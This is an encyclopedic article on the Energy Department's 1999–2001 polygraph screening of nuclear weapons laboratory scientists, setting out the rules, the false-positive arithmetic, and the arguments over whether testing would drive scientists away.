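# Effects of polygraph and vetting requirements on recruiting and retaining scientists

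## Polygraph screening and the Energy Department's programme, 1999–2001

Governments vet scientists before giving them access to military secrets. The checks range from a look at bank records to a polygraph, or lie detector, test. Scientists have often warned that such vetting drives good people out of secret work or deters them from entering it. Much of the argument concerns one episode in the United States, where between 1999 and 2001 the Department of Energy and Congress made thousands of people in the nuclear weapons complex liable to polygraph tests. They included scientists at the three laboratories that design the weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. The department owns these laboratories but contractors run them, so most of their scientists are contractor employees, not civil servants.

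### How the test works

A polygraph charts breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweat-gland activity while a person answers yes-or-no questions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains. It does not detect lies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review that the department commissioned, describes a typical session. The examiner places tubes around the person's upper chest and abdomen to record breathing, plates on two fingers to pick up skin changes caused by sweat, and a blood-pressure cuff around an upper arm. They go through the questions together before starting one or more runs of four to seven minutes each. The appointment takes about two and a half hours if nothing needs following up.

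Some questions are "relevant", such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" Others are control questions, meant to provoke a physical reaction for comparison. If the person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions than to the controls, the examiner treats the difference as a sign of deception. Most of the scientific dispute is about this step, because an honest person's pulse can also quicken at a question about spying. The examiner reports a significant response, no significant response, or no opinion, and other examiners review the charts.

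A specific-incident polygraph concerns one known event, such as a theft, and both the examiner and the person tested know what a "yes" would mean. Polygraph screening tests applicants or employees whom nobody suspects of a particular offence. A screening question such as "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" might bring to mind a deliberate leak or a careless remark at a conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of specific-incident tests and found that they distinguished lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection. The Council judged that screening was almost certainly less accurate, and it found only one study, which was flawed, that directly addressed the accuracy of screening job applicants.

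The Energy Department used a counterintelligence-scope polygraph, a screening test limited to six topics: espionage, terrorism, sabotage, leaks of classified information, unauthorised contacts with foreigners, and deliberate harm to government information or defence systems, including malicious misuse. Examiners could not ask about beliefs or about private conduct unrelated to counterintelligence.

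A false positive is an innocent person whom the test marks as deceptive. (The deputy energy secretary, McSlarrow (2003), also counted innocent people with inconclusive results in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, his testimony to a Senate committee.) The number of false positives for every real spy depends partly on the base rate, the share of the tested group who are guilty, which the National Research Council presumed to be very low at the weapons laboratories. Richard Willing reported in USA Today that the council's study put the likely number of false positives at about 1,600 in a group of 10,000 employees. If ten of those employees were spies and the test caught them all, investigators would have about 1,610 people to look into, of whom about one in 160 would be a spy. McSlarrow replied that the department's own false-positive rate was far smaller, but the figure was classified,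 so outsiders could not check it.

### Clearances and background investigations

Most of the people the department wanted to test already had jobs and security clearances, which permit access to classified information. The department's highest clearance, the Q clearance, is required for Top Secret national security information and for Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons information. Officials decide whether to grant a clearance after a background investigation, in which investigators search government, credit and criminal records and interview neighbours, co-workers and others who know the person. Clearance holders at the laboratories also faced periodic reinvestigation, monitoring of their financial records and restrictions on what they could publish, and some had to take drug tests and medical assessments.

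In the final version of its *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), the Department of Energy justified adding a polygraph by arguing that friends, neighbours and bank records show only how a person looks to others, while a polygraph gives "an internal view" of how people understand their own behaviour. Officials also expected the test to deter people who already held clearances from turning to espionage. People now had to pass the polygraph, as well as hold a clearance, to enter particular programmes.

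### Why testing came to the laboratories

The department had long used polygraphs to investigate particular events, but before 1999 it had never used them for screening. The change followed years of critical security reviews and, in 1998, intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. In February of that year President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 61, a classified order to strengthen the department's counterintelligence. The public record does not make clear how firmly he asked for polygraphs. In the August 1999 proposal, also titled the department's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), officials listed "implementation of a polygraph program" among his instructions. In the final rule four months later, they listed polygraphs among measures that the response "may include".

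Suspicion over the Chinese case fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but in December 1999 they obtained an indictment on 59 felony counts over his handling of classified weapons information. They alleged that he had gathered information from a classified network and downloaded it to an unclassified one, intending to injure the United States and give a foreign nation an advantage, according to Nextgov's *Lee indictment ignites polygraph, security debate* (1999). Lee pleaded guilty the following year to one count of unlawfully retaining national security information.

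A second alarm came in mid-2000, when two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos and later turned up. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, responded with polygraph tests, according to Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests*. Those tests concerned a known event, so they were not screening. Congress had by then made screening compulsory, so the missing drives could have influenced only its later expansion.

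### The rules and the number of people they covered

The number of people liable to screening rose, fell and rose again within two years.

| Date | Measure | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1999 | Internal department notice | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Proposed rule, adding contractor employees | About 3,000 |
| October 1999 | First law | About 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson's plan for carrying out the final rule | About 800 |
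| October 2000 | Second law | About 20,000 |
| December 2001 | Third law, ordering a new programme | No new figure |

The Congressional Research Service's count of about 800 federal and contractor employees under the March 1999 programme is doubtful. The notice that began the programme applied only to federal employees, and for the number its briefing cites a December 1999 department press release, which gives 800 as the total for a different plan.

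The August proposal mattered most to the scientists because it covered contractor employees. It made eight categories of post eligible for testing, including counterintelligence and intelligence staff, people in Special Access Programs (secret projects with extra controls on entry), people with nuclear explosive duties or access to large quantities of weapons material, and people with access to designated information on weapon design. The department received 105 written comments and heard 87 speakers at four public hearings, and many of those who responded objected.

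Congress acted before the outcome was known. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000*, which became law on 5 October 1999, required tests for everyone with access to Special Access Programs and to the Personnel Security and Assurance Programs, the latter covering people with access to weapons-grade material. New entrants to either kind of programme had to be tested first, and those already inside had to be retested at least every five years. After that, the secretary could no longer drop the idea. The usual figure of 13,000 somewhat overstates how many people the law immediately required to be tested, because it counts four categories, and for two of them Congress asked only for a plan to extend testing within 180 days.

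Richardson thought the law required testing far too many people. In the Department of Energy's press release of 13 December, *DOE Polygraph Implementation Plan Announced* (1999), he put the number at about 800 and promised to ask Congress to narrow the law. His memorandum of the same day, *Counterintelligence Polygraph Implementation Plan* (Richardson, 1999), lists them as all counterintelligence staff, security inspectors, weapons scientists and engineers with nuclear explosive duties, people with full technical knowledge of certain Special Access Programs, and people with authority to move unclassified files off classified computers. This last task was close to what prosecutors accused Lee of abusing. The law still applied, so anyone newly entering one of the programmes that Congress had named had to take the test first. *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded* (Pincus, 2000), a Washington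 Post report, describes the 800 as the people Richardson hoped to test immediately, with another 2,200 to follow.

Congress widened the law. Its *Conference Report on H.R. 5408* (2000) contains the text that Clinton signed at the end of October 2000, despite his objections to the polygraph provisions. The law added everyone with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a class of closely held intelligence, and made the remaining categories in the department's rule statutory requirements. The estimate of 20,000 counts some people twice, because many belonged to more than one programme. Without the overlaps, the total was about 16,000, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003), an earlier edition of the congressional briefing. The secretary could waive the test for someone important to national security, but only once per person and for no more than 120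 days. Legislators also anticipated the argument about losing scientists, writing that the criteria for these waivers "shall not include the need to maintain the scientific vitality of the laboratory."

In November 2000 the department contracted with the National Academy of Sciences for a review of the evidence on polygraphs, which the academy's research arm, the National Research Council, carried out. In December 2001, before the review was finished, Congress ordered a new testing programme that would take its results into account. The National Research Council states that this law suspended the existing programme. The text in Congress' *Conference Report on S. 1438* suggests otherwise, since the old mandate would lapse only 30 days after the secretary certified that a new rule was fully in place. In 2003 McSlarrow was still describing the old programme as current, and the department did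 not finally replace it until it issued the *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), which cut the number of people liable to testing.

### How many people took the test

Far fewer people took a polygraph than the headcounts suggest. By early November 2000, the department had tested just under 1,500 people, its counterintelligence director, Edward Curran, said in *New polygraph law may mean tests for thousands of lab employees* (Widener, 2000). He said that none had failed and that the tests had caught no spies. Curran did not explain what he counted as failing, and the rules allowed a second test and an investigation before any final decision, so his answer does not show how many people had a bad first result.

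A Los Alamos spokesman said the expanded law covered more than 2,000 of the laboratory's employees, about 100 of whom had taken a test (McKee, 2000, *2,000-Plus Polygraphs Likely at Lab*). The department's figure of 1,500 included people who were not scientists, because the 1999 law also applied to guards and to the truck drivers who move nuclear materials. New guards and drivers could not start work without a test, and a senior official told Pincus that this had delayed the testing of scientists.

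The department could not have caught up quickly, because it had only about a dozen examiners, who together could give roughly 1,000 tests a year, and Congress had provided no extra money. At that pace, testing 16,000 people would have taken 16 years, though the law called for a retest every five. An official told Pincus that the expanded programme would take five years to complete, which would have required about three times the capacity. When Cumming writes in 2003 that the department "polygraphs approximately 16,000 employees", the figure must refer to people liable to testing. Any study of the effect on staffing in these years therefore has to distinguish the small group that took the test from the much larger group that expected to.

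### What happened to people who refused or failed

In August 1999 the department called its tests voluntary. Many commenters pointed out that they could lose their work if they refused, and officials dropped the word from the final rule, which required written consent instead. An applicant who refused a test required by Congress could not be given the post, but managers could decide whether to reject an applicant who refused a test required only by the department's rule. The same distinction applied to people already in a post, for whom the consequence of refusing was losing access to the information or activity that required the test. Leaving before the test was finished could count as a refusal.

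No one lost a Q clearance for refusing a polygraph, and the Department of Energy could not note the refusal in a federal employee's personnel file. The department would look for another job for that employee within commuting distance, but it acknowledged that if the employee's skills applied only to the closed programme, it might have no reasonable option except dismissal. Contractor employees had a weaker assurance, since the department said only that it "strongly encourages" contractors to look for other work for them.

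When someone failed the test, the examiner first interviewed them about the troublesome answers, without the sensors. If serious questions remained, the department offered a second test, and if that did not resolve them, it had to open a full investigation. Counterintelligence staff then weighed the results together with the security file and advised the programme's manager whether the person should have access. If the manager disagreed, the secretary decided. Losing access could lead to a review of the person's clearance, and the department could refer doubts about loyalty to the FBI.

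Neither the department nor its contractors could dismiss or discipline anyone solely because of a polygraph result. According to the December press release, a result could not be the sole reason for denying access either. The rule contained no such explicit ban, and in 2003 McSlarrow was still recommending that the department adopt one. People who took the test and lost access could ask for reconsideration, but under the rule those who had refused the test could not.

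## The case that screening drives scientists away

The department published its proposed rule on 18 August 1999 and took comments until 4 October. During those seven weeks, laboratory staff argued that polygraphs would catch few spies and would make the weapons programme lose people it could not easily replace, leaving the country less secure. Congress made screening compulsory the day after comments closed.

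### Who protested

More than 300 nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the tests, arguing that polygraphs are unreliable (Saldarini, *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized*). At Livermore, an employees' organisation called the Society of Professional Scientists and Engineers ran a petition on its website that had 466 signatures from weapons laboratory workers by January 2000 (Daukantas, *Energy labs tighten up*). *Polygraphs and You*, a guide by a New Mexico campaign group called the Los Alamos Study Group, quotes the society's earlier position statement of 13 August, which warned of "intimidation and resentment". The signatures show opposition to the tests, but they don't show that anyone planned to leave. Still, the Los Alamos signers were weapons designers, who would be the hardest staff for a laboratory to replace.

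The Department of Energy held its four hearings between 14 and 22 September, one at each laboratory and one in Washington. Saldarini reported that nearly all the scientists who spoke were critical. The department's transcript of the morning session at Livermore records 20 speakers from the floor, none of whom supported the proposal. People who attend a hearing are not a fair sample of the staff, but these speakers were hardly opposed to secrecy. Several had held clearances for decades, and one, Thomas Thomson, had helped design and carry out 24 underground nuclear tests.

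Douglas Post made the fullest argument about staffing. At Livermore, he led about 100 physicists, computer scientists and engineers who wrote programs to simulate nuclear weapons accurately enough to replace real nuclear tests. His staff could earn more in Silicon Valley, 45 miles away, often with stock options. At the lab, they waited up to a year or more for a clearance, worked behind barbed wire and had little public record of their achievements. Finding, clearing and training a new recruit took one and a half to two years. Post would now also have to tell recruits about the polygraph, and two people he had offered jobs had already said it frightened them.

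Post had recently taken a polygraph himself, for a National Security Agency clearance, and thought that some of his colleagues' fears were perhaps unfounded. But he considered his own opinion irrelevant, because people who were scared of the test could work somewhere else. *Statement of Steven Aftergood* (1999), delivered at the Washington hearing on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, made the same point. Aftergood argued that if enough scientists left or stayed away, the damage would be real even if their worries were "merely unfounded prejudices". His argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if the polygraph works well. He also quoted the director of Los Alamos, John Browne, who had told his staff that the issue had caused "great anxiety" and would most likely have a very strong effect on keeping and hiring people.

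Some members of Congress agreed. Tauscher (1999), a California congresswoman, asked Richardson for a complete moratorium and reported that many Livermore scientists would rather retire early than face random testing. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico sent Richardson five objections. The last was that the programme would make it much harder to attract and keep the best scientists. The state's other senator, Pete Domenici, asked Richardson only to carry out the tests carefully, but he also worried about the "incorrect loss of key researchers".

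Many commenters on the draft rule also predicted that staff would leave, and many thought the loss would weaken the research behind the nuclear deterrent enough to threaten national security. The Department of Energy concluded in its final rule that the new law did not allow it to accept general objections to screening. Writing from Los Alamos, Munroe called the rule "fearful and Orwellian" in *A Critique of the New DOE Polygraph Policy* and complained that people could neither appeal nor see their own charts. He overstated the first complaint, since people who took the test and lost access could ask for reconsideration.

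### The Sandia scientists' study

The most careful version of the case came from Sandia. The laboratory's president, C. Paul Robinson, admitted he did not know what position its managers should take on polygraphs and asked its senior scientists and engineers for advice. Nine of them answered on 21 October 1999 in *Polygraphs and Security*.

The usual theory is that a polygraph detects a liar's fear of being caught, so it should work best on people who believe in it. The panel doubted that staff with graduate degrees in the physical sciences would believe in it. The panel thought 90% accuracy was a reasonable expectation for a well-controlled test about a specific incident, but it found no adequate studies of screening. In one controlled trial of screening tests by the Defense Department's Polygraph Institute, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 83.3%, even after the researchers excluded inconclusive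 results. The panel also doubted that the test would stop a spy who had learned how to beat it.

A test this unreliable would accuse innocent people, and an accusation could damage a career even if investigators later cleared the person. No one can prove that they have never passed on a secret. The panel wanted to know whether people would lose access to their work while under investigation, who would make decisions about their careers, and what further evidence those decisions would require.

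The Sandia panel predicted that other people would refuse to take the test, some on principle because no one had shown that the polygraph was valid. The panel understood that the department would move them to equivalent jobs without access to secrets, but weapons work is so specialised that there might be no equivalent job. Even a successful move could hold back someone's promotion. Aftergood noted that Browne had admitted to his staff at Los Alamos that he would not be able to find "thousands of unclassified jobs" for people who refused.

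The panel also expected the test to deter some talented people from applying. It thought these effects would erode the quality of the technical staff over the long term. In the short term, it expected lower morale and weaker commitment, which it considered a security problem in itself because committed employees help protect against subversion. The panel cited a survey of Sandia employees in support, but the decline in quality was a forecast, and the panel had no data on departures.

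The Sandia panel recommended tightening security in other ways, with more rigorous background investigations, stricter limits on who could see which secrets, and computer systems that would prevent any single insider from stealing "the whole store". It believed the government was introducing polygraphs to placate Congress.

### How many innocent people the test would accuse

The Sandia panel gave an example in which the department tests 5,000 employees, 1% of whom are disloyal, and the test is right 90% of the time for loyal and disloyal people alike. The test flags 45 of the 50 disloyal employees and misses 5. It clears 4,455 of the 4,950 loyal employees and wrongly flags 495. Of the 540 people flagged, 495, or 91.7%, are innocent. Loyal employees so outnumber disloyal ones that even a modest error rate produces far more false accusations than correct ones.

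The example's assumptions favor the polygraph. The 90% figure comes from specific-incident tests, and 50 traitors among 5,000 people with Q clearances would be an extraordinary number. At the Livermore hearing, Michael Axelrod, who had worked at the laboratory for about 25 years, made a similar calculation assuming one spy per 1,000 employees, which he thought was still too many for people who had already passed a background investigation. By his figures, someone who failed the test had less than a 1% chance of being a spy.

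The table keeps Sandia's 90% accuracy and lowers the base rate. The fractions are averages over many such groups.

| Disloyal people among 5,000 | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people accused | Share of the accused who are innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (1%, Sandia's example) | 45 | 5 | 495 | 91.7% |
| 5 (0.1%) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 499.5 | 99.1% |
| 1 (0.02%) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 499.9 | 99.8% |

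The number of innocent people accused hardly changes, because nearly everyone who takes the test is loyal. The number of spies caught falls from 45 to less than one. A loyal scientist considering a job at the laboratory faces a 10% risk of false accusation in every row.

Even if the test were somewhat more accurate, most of its accusations would still be false. Gordon Barland of the Polygraph Institute told the Livermore hearing about three mock screening studies in which examiners, when they reached a decision, correctly classified 93% of the guilty participants and 94% of the innocent ones. In Sandia's example, those rates would produce 297 false accusations and about 47 correct ones.

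### Why fewer accusations mean more missed spies

Department officials expected positive results from about 2% of the people they tested, or 100 in a group of 5,000, rather than one in ten. Examiners can lower that figure by requiring a stronger reaction before they call someone deceptive. The Sandia panel called this a "Catch 22" because a higher threshold protects honest people who are merely nervous but also lets through spies who react only moderately.

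How many spies get through depends on how well the test separates liars from honest people. The National Research Council later expressed this as an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen honest person. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The index is easy to confuse with Sandia's percentage, but under the Council's simple statistical model, a test that correctly classifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people has an index of about 0.965. The Council thought screening in the field was highly unlikely to reach even 0.90.

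The same model shows what happens when examiners set the threshold so that only 2% of loyal employees fail:

| Accuracy index | Spies who pass |
| --- | --- |
| 0.965 (equivalent to Sandia's 90%) | About 30% |
| 0.90 | About 60% |
| 0.80 | About 80% |

Most spies therefore pass at any accuracy the Council considered realistic, though not at the accuracy in Sandia's own example. The Sandia panel went further and doubted that a test this lenient would catch or deter any subversives. That is too strong, since even in the bottom row the test catches about one spy in five.

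A low rate of false accusations might not have reassured the staff either. David Dearborn, a Livermore physicist, calculated that the 0.2% error rate he had heard in official claims would mean 15 wrongly accused people in an organisation the size of Livermore. Retests would add to the risk. If a loyal scientist had a 2% chance of failing each test, and the results were independent, being tested every five years over a 30-year career would give that scientist about an 11% chance of failing at least one of the six tests.

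### What the National Research Council concluded

The National Research Council examined the same choice with far more evidence. If ten of 10,000 employees were spies, a "suspicious" threshold, strict enough to catch 80% of them, would falsely flag about 1,600 people, or 200 for every spy caught. The Council expected the real ratio to be worse because its calculation assumed an accuracy index as high as 0.90. A "friendly" threshold would spare most of those people but miss most of the spies. The Council inferred that the Energy Department was using a friendly threshold because so few of its tests showed a significant response. The Defense Department appeared to be doing the same. Of the 8,784 people it had given counterintelligence-scope tests, only 290, or about 3%, had reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information.

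The National Research Council said polygraph screening presents an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It accepted that polygraphs might deter some spies or prompt confessions, but judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

The National Research Council was more tentative about staffing. It listed as a possible drawback of screening that tests could "deter people with scarce and highly valuable skills" from joining national security organisations or staying in them. Some people might leave because a false positive had put them under suspicion, and others because they feared one. The Council did not count scientists who had resigned or turned down jobs, and it advised against a numerical cost-benefit analysis because the evidence for many of the quantities was too weak and people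 disagreed about how to value them. Its review therefore strongly supports the protesters on the test's accuracy, but gives them much weaker support on the loss of staff.

The Council said that turning away an applicant usually does less harm than losing an employee, because the applicant has not yet acquired specialised skills or secret knowledge. It added that losing a nuclear physicist does more harm than losing a baggage screener, because the physicist is hard to replace and will struggle to find another job.

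### Failing, refusing and resenting

The protesters tended not to distinguish among three ways a polygraph could cause a laboratory to lose scientists. People might fail the test, refuse to take it, or resent it so much that they left or worked less well. The Department of Energy's Livermore transcript contains examples of all three, and each would lead to the loss of different people at different times.

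Mark Mallah, a former FBI agent, said the FBI investigated him for almost two years solely because of the result of a routine counterintelligence-scope test in 1995. By his account, agents watched him around the clock, searched his home and interviewed friends he had not seen for a decade, and an aeroplane flew over his house every morning. He eventually cleared his name. Losses from failed tests should fall on good and mediocre scientists alike, and their number depends on how many people take the test and where examiners set the threshold. At the expected rate of 2%, the department's first 1,500 tests would have produced about 30 positive results, but its counterintelligence director said that nobody had failed. Direct losses from failing were therefore probably very small in the first two years.

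Fear of failing could affect many more people, since it depends on the error rate they believe the test has. Jane Dignon, who had worked at Livermore for nearly ten years, quoted a psychologist's estimate that an innocent person has nearly a 50% chance of failing. She worried about her career and her five-year-old daughter. Someone who believed that figure might leave well before their test, even if the examiners were lenient.

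John Hobson, a computer scientist with 27 years at Livermore, intended to refuse the polygraph, which he considered about as rational as tea leaves and Ouija boards. If refusing ended his career, he said, "so be it". When scientists refuse, the laboratories should lose people from the posts that the rules cover, at about the time the department calls them for testing. Refusals should also be fairly easy to count, because each one leads to a transfer, a loss of access or a dismissal. A lenient threshold would not prevent them, but a good supply of unclassified jobs would. Tom Reitter, a mechanical engineer, warned that there were already too few of those jobs and that refusers would have to compete for them. Jeffrey Colvin, a physicist who recruited young researchers for the laboratory, argued without offering evidence that the refusers were the people to keep, because anyone who gave in to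 pressure from the department might also give in to a foreign agent.

People can resent the test even if they pass it or never take it. Lee Busby, a computer scientist, felt that his work rested on mutual trust and that the proposal turned his loyalty from a matter of honour into one of coercion. Richard Sharp, who had been in the business for 30 years, said he would take the test under duress because he could not afford to quit. He told the officials that if he were three or four years older, he would throw his badge in their faces and walk out.

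Resignation figures would not include people like Sharp, and Reitter expected such cases to be common. He thought staff between 40 and 60 would put up with a great deal because they wanted their pensions and outside employers preferred younger people. He expected the best and the youngest to leave first because they had the most choice. If he was right, turnover might barely change for years while the quality of the staff fell.

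Resentment is also the hardest of the three to attribute to the polygraph, because the staff had many other grievances at the time. Post told the hearing that he had lost four of his best people in two months over security issues, but the reasons he gave for two of them were a 13-month wait for a clearance and a general unease about the security regime. Reitter did not claim to know how large the effect would be. He asked for "very detailed research" on how polygraphs affected hiring and keeping the best people before anyone dismissed the effect.

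## The case that screening is worth what it costs in staff

Energy Department officials did not deny that the laboratories might lose some scientists because of polygraphs, but they argued that the loss would be modest and that the secrets mattered more. Edward Curran, the counterintelligence director, went further in October 1999, three weeks after Congress made testing compulsory. He testified that protecting national security must be the only criterion for giving anyone access to secrets (House Committee on Commerce, *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, 2000). On that view, staffing matters only if losing scientists endangers the country, as the protesters claimed it would.

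### The Energy Department's reasons

In its final rule of December 1999, the Department of Energy gave three reasons for its polygraph programme. The main one was that the prospect of a test would deter people from leaking secrets, and the test itself would reveal leaks early enough to limit the damage. The polygraph would also speed up some clearances, because applicants who volunteered for a test could get an interim Q clearance while investigators checked their backgrounds. Finally, employees under suspicion could ask for a test to help settle the matter quickly.

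Faster clearances might even have helped recruiters such as Douglas Post. But people volunteered for both the test that sped up a clearance and the one that could help clear their names. Neither use justifies testing people who object, so the case for compulsory screening depends on deterrence and early warning.

Many commenters predicted that staff would leave, and the department replied that its hiring problems were older than the polygraph. In March 1999 the Chiles Commission, which studied nuclear weapons expertise, had already described the department as being in a war for talent with private companies. The department added that the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, all used polygraphs in hiring and still attracted excellent scientists. It gave no hiring figures for any of these agencies.

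The Chiles Commission's findings show that other things besides the polygraph were keeping scientists away, but not that the polygraph made no difference. Another deterrent does the most harm at a laboratory that already struggles to hire. One senior official seems to have concluded the opposite. When told that the polygraph would make it harder to recruit and keep top scientists, the official answered that this was already difficult in such an economy, "so what's the difference?"

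The department had a better answer to commenters who wanted other security measures instead, such as more frequent background investigations, monitoring of bank accounts, spot checks at the gates and even sting operations. It thought these would be "exceedingly intrusive" if it applied them to everyone, whereas a polygraph did not require constant monitoring. The commenters had not shown that scientists would resent these measures any less than the polygraph.

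### What one spy can cost

When a scientist resigns, the laboratory loses one person's work and, by Post's estimate, needs up to two years to find, clear and train a replacement. A spy can give away the work of thousands of people, and the loss of a weapon design is permanent. The Joint Security Commission, which reviewed security in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, wrote in *Personnel Security* (1994) that recent history offered plenty of proof of the damage one cleared person can do. Curran told the House that more than 110,000 people in the Energy Department's complex held clearances.

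Whether this justifies screening depends on how many spies the test stops. Suppose the department tests 5,000 people, one of whom is a spy, and sets the threshold so that 2% of the loyal employees fail. If the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the National Research Council expected of real screening, it has about a 40% chance of catching the spy. Suppose 50 people leave because of the test. Leaving deterrence aside, the programme breaks even if catching a spy prevents as much harm as 125 departures would cause (50 divided by 0.4). With an index of 0.80, the figure is 250 departures.

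Someone worried about a stolen warhead design might accept either number. But the calculation assumes that there is a spy and that examiners catch the spy before the secrets are gone. If all 5,000 people are loyal, the laboratories lose 50 of them and gain nothing, unless the tests discourage someone from becoming a spy later.

Curran defended the polygraph as a valuable deterrent to anyone with access to secrets who was contemplating espionage, though he did not consider it infallible or "a CI [counterintelligence] panacea." The Joint Security Commission cited some support for the claim of deterrence. A 1993 study by the Director of Central Intelligence's Counterintelligence Center had concluded that the polygraph was a significant deterrent to espionage, and the CIA's inspector general believed it had reduced fraud. The commission did not explain how either had estimated the espionage or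 fraud that would have occurred without the polygraph.

Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works. The commission pointed out that a practised deceiver who doubts the polygraph may beat it, and the Sandia panel had thought that physical scientists would be especially likely to doubt it. The Department of Energy admitted that foreign agents had sometimes beaten the test, but said that the techniques for doing so, though easy to teach in a laboratory, are much harder to use in real life.

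### Whether the test deters the right people

Losing an applicant does no harm if the employer would have regretted hiring that person. Officials told both the Joint Security Commission and the Moynihan Commission, a later inquiry into government secrecy, that the polygraph keeps some unsuitable people from applying. The National Research Council also accepted that screening might deter poor security risks and elicit admissions.

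The CIA's medical office told the Joint Security Commission that its polygraphs let it detect and screen out 50% to 75% of the most troubled applicants. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* reports that the NSA told the White House in 1993 that more than 95% of its information on people who fell short of clearance standards came from admissions during the polygraph process. If the test brings out this much, people with something serious to hide have good reason to apply elsewhere.

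However, these figures cover only people who applied and took the test. Nobody has shown that people the polygraph deters are worse risks than those who accept it. Jeffrey Colvin, the Livermore recruiter, believed the reverse, also without evidence.

The figures also come from a broader test than the Energy Department's. The CIA and the NSA gave applicants a full-scope polygraph, which covers crime, drugs, alcohol, debt and mental health as well as espionage. The Joint Security Commission found that the personal questions, particularly those on crime and illegal drugs, had always produced the most information. The Energy Department had promised its scientists not to ask these questions, so it could expect to screen out far fewer applicants with a history of drug use than the CIA did.

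Deterring bad applicants would also do little to stop espionage. Both commissions found that very few people take a government job intending to spy. The Moynihan Commission described Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, two foreign agents who had got through initial screening, as rare exceptions. The most damaging spies of recent years had turned to espionage only after many years of trusted service.

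It's also unclear how much of the information required a polygraph. The Moynihan Commission cited a 1996 report by a Defense Department research centre, which found that in 81% of cases where investigators had found incriminating information, the person under investigation had supplied it in an interview or on a questionnaire. The NSA's higher figure may be partly due to the order of its checks, since agencies that used the polygraph gave it before the background investigation, so many admissions came out during the test first.

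### Agencies that test everyone

Members of Congress found it strange that the laboratories did not require a test that was routine at other secret agencies. At the hearing in October 1999, Christopher Cox, who had chaired the House inquiry into Chinese espionage, asked Curran whom the CIA tested. Curran said it tested all its employees, including secretaries and night watchmen. Cox then asked whether any nuclear weapons scientist had taken a polygraph outside a criminal investigation. Curran said that, as far as he knew, practically none had. The Energy Department had tested about 95 people by then, mostly Curran's own counterintelligence staff.

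The best evidence that scientists will tolerate screening comes from agencies that already use it. The CIA and the NSA asked applicants more personal questions than the Energy Department planned to ask, and the NSA still employed world-class mathematicians. The Joint Security Commission saw no "ground swell" of hostility to the polygraph among the government and contractor employees who took it most often. The surveys it consulted suggested that most people who had taken a screening polygraph thought the examiners were fair and professional. Officials at the CIA and the NSA believed that the quality of their staff would suffer immeasurably without the polygraph.

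But a survey of people who have taken the test leaves out everyone who refused it or never applied. The commission also heard claims that agencies lose talent when suitable people refuse the test, but it had no figures for those losses. The Moynihan Commission came a little closer to a figure. Security officials at one agency reported that about 10% of applicants withdrew after applying for a clearance, often because they could no longer afford to wait. The officials did not mention the polygraph as a reason. No one has established how many more mathematicians the NSA could hire, or how much better they would be, if it dropped the test.

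A mathematician who joins the NSA knows about the polygraph beforehand and has already decided to put up with it, but the laboratories imposed it on people who had joined on other terms, some of them decades earlier, and who could lose their work if they refused. The NSA's success is therefore better evidence of what might happen at the laboratories after a generation of new hiring than of what would happen in 2000. Even then the comparison is limited, because some of the people Post was trying to hire had told him that the test frightened them.

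The Defense Department is a closer match. According to the Joint Security Commission, the department gave counterintelligence-scope polygraph tests to people who already held sensitive posts and needed access to a particular secret programme. The department reported to Congress each year on the security admissions these tests produced, some of which earlier investigations had missed. But people who declined a test did not necessarily lose their existing work, and the commission did not say how many declined.

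Curran had seen universal testing go wrong at the CIA, where he worked after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, an officer who had spied for Moscow. The agency went back through its old polygraph charts and found hundreds of employees who had failed the counterintelligence questions. Curran told the House there obviously weren't that many spies. Everybody failed when asked whether they had ever disclosed classified information without authorisation, because they handled such information every day. His group asked instead whether they had illegally passed secrets to a foreign agent, and this resolved 85% of the cases. Curran took this as proof that a narrow test works better, which favoured the department's plan. But with hundreds of cases, a resolution rate of 85% still left dozens of people under suspicion.

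### The Redmond panel

In late 1999 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence set up a three-person team to examine counterintelligence at the laboratories, led by Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. The other two members were committee staff, one from each party. The committee's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) calls the polygraph "an essential element" of counterintelligence, though not definitive in its results.

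The panel met almost no one at the laboratories who liked the idea of polygraph testing. Attitudes ranged from "cautiously and rationally negative" to "emotionally and irrationally negative". Livermore staff wore buttons urging people to say no to the polygraph. Others told the panel that the country needed them more than they needed it, and several believed that many scientists would quit. The panel thought many employees saw themselves as too special and indispensable for such a demeaning test.

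Redmond's team attributed much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. It reasoned that scientists are most comfortable with precise and reliable techniques, so many who had never taken a polygraph doubted that it could be useful. Mathematicians at the NSA, however, met the polygraph as a "given" from the start of their careers. Post, who had taken a polygraph and thought some of the fears unfounded, fits this explanation. But the team conceded that the polygraph was not precise and reliable, and three years later the National Research Council reviewed the evidence and reached much the same view of its accuracy as the sceptics. More experience of the test might have calmed people's nerves without answering their objection about accuracy.

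The panel also shared one of the scientists' main worries, false positives. It expected a significant number and wanted to know what the department would do with the people wrongly flagged. It noted that no government organisation had ever used the polygraph to threaten the clearances, and so the livelihoods, of so many people who already held them.

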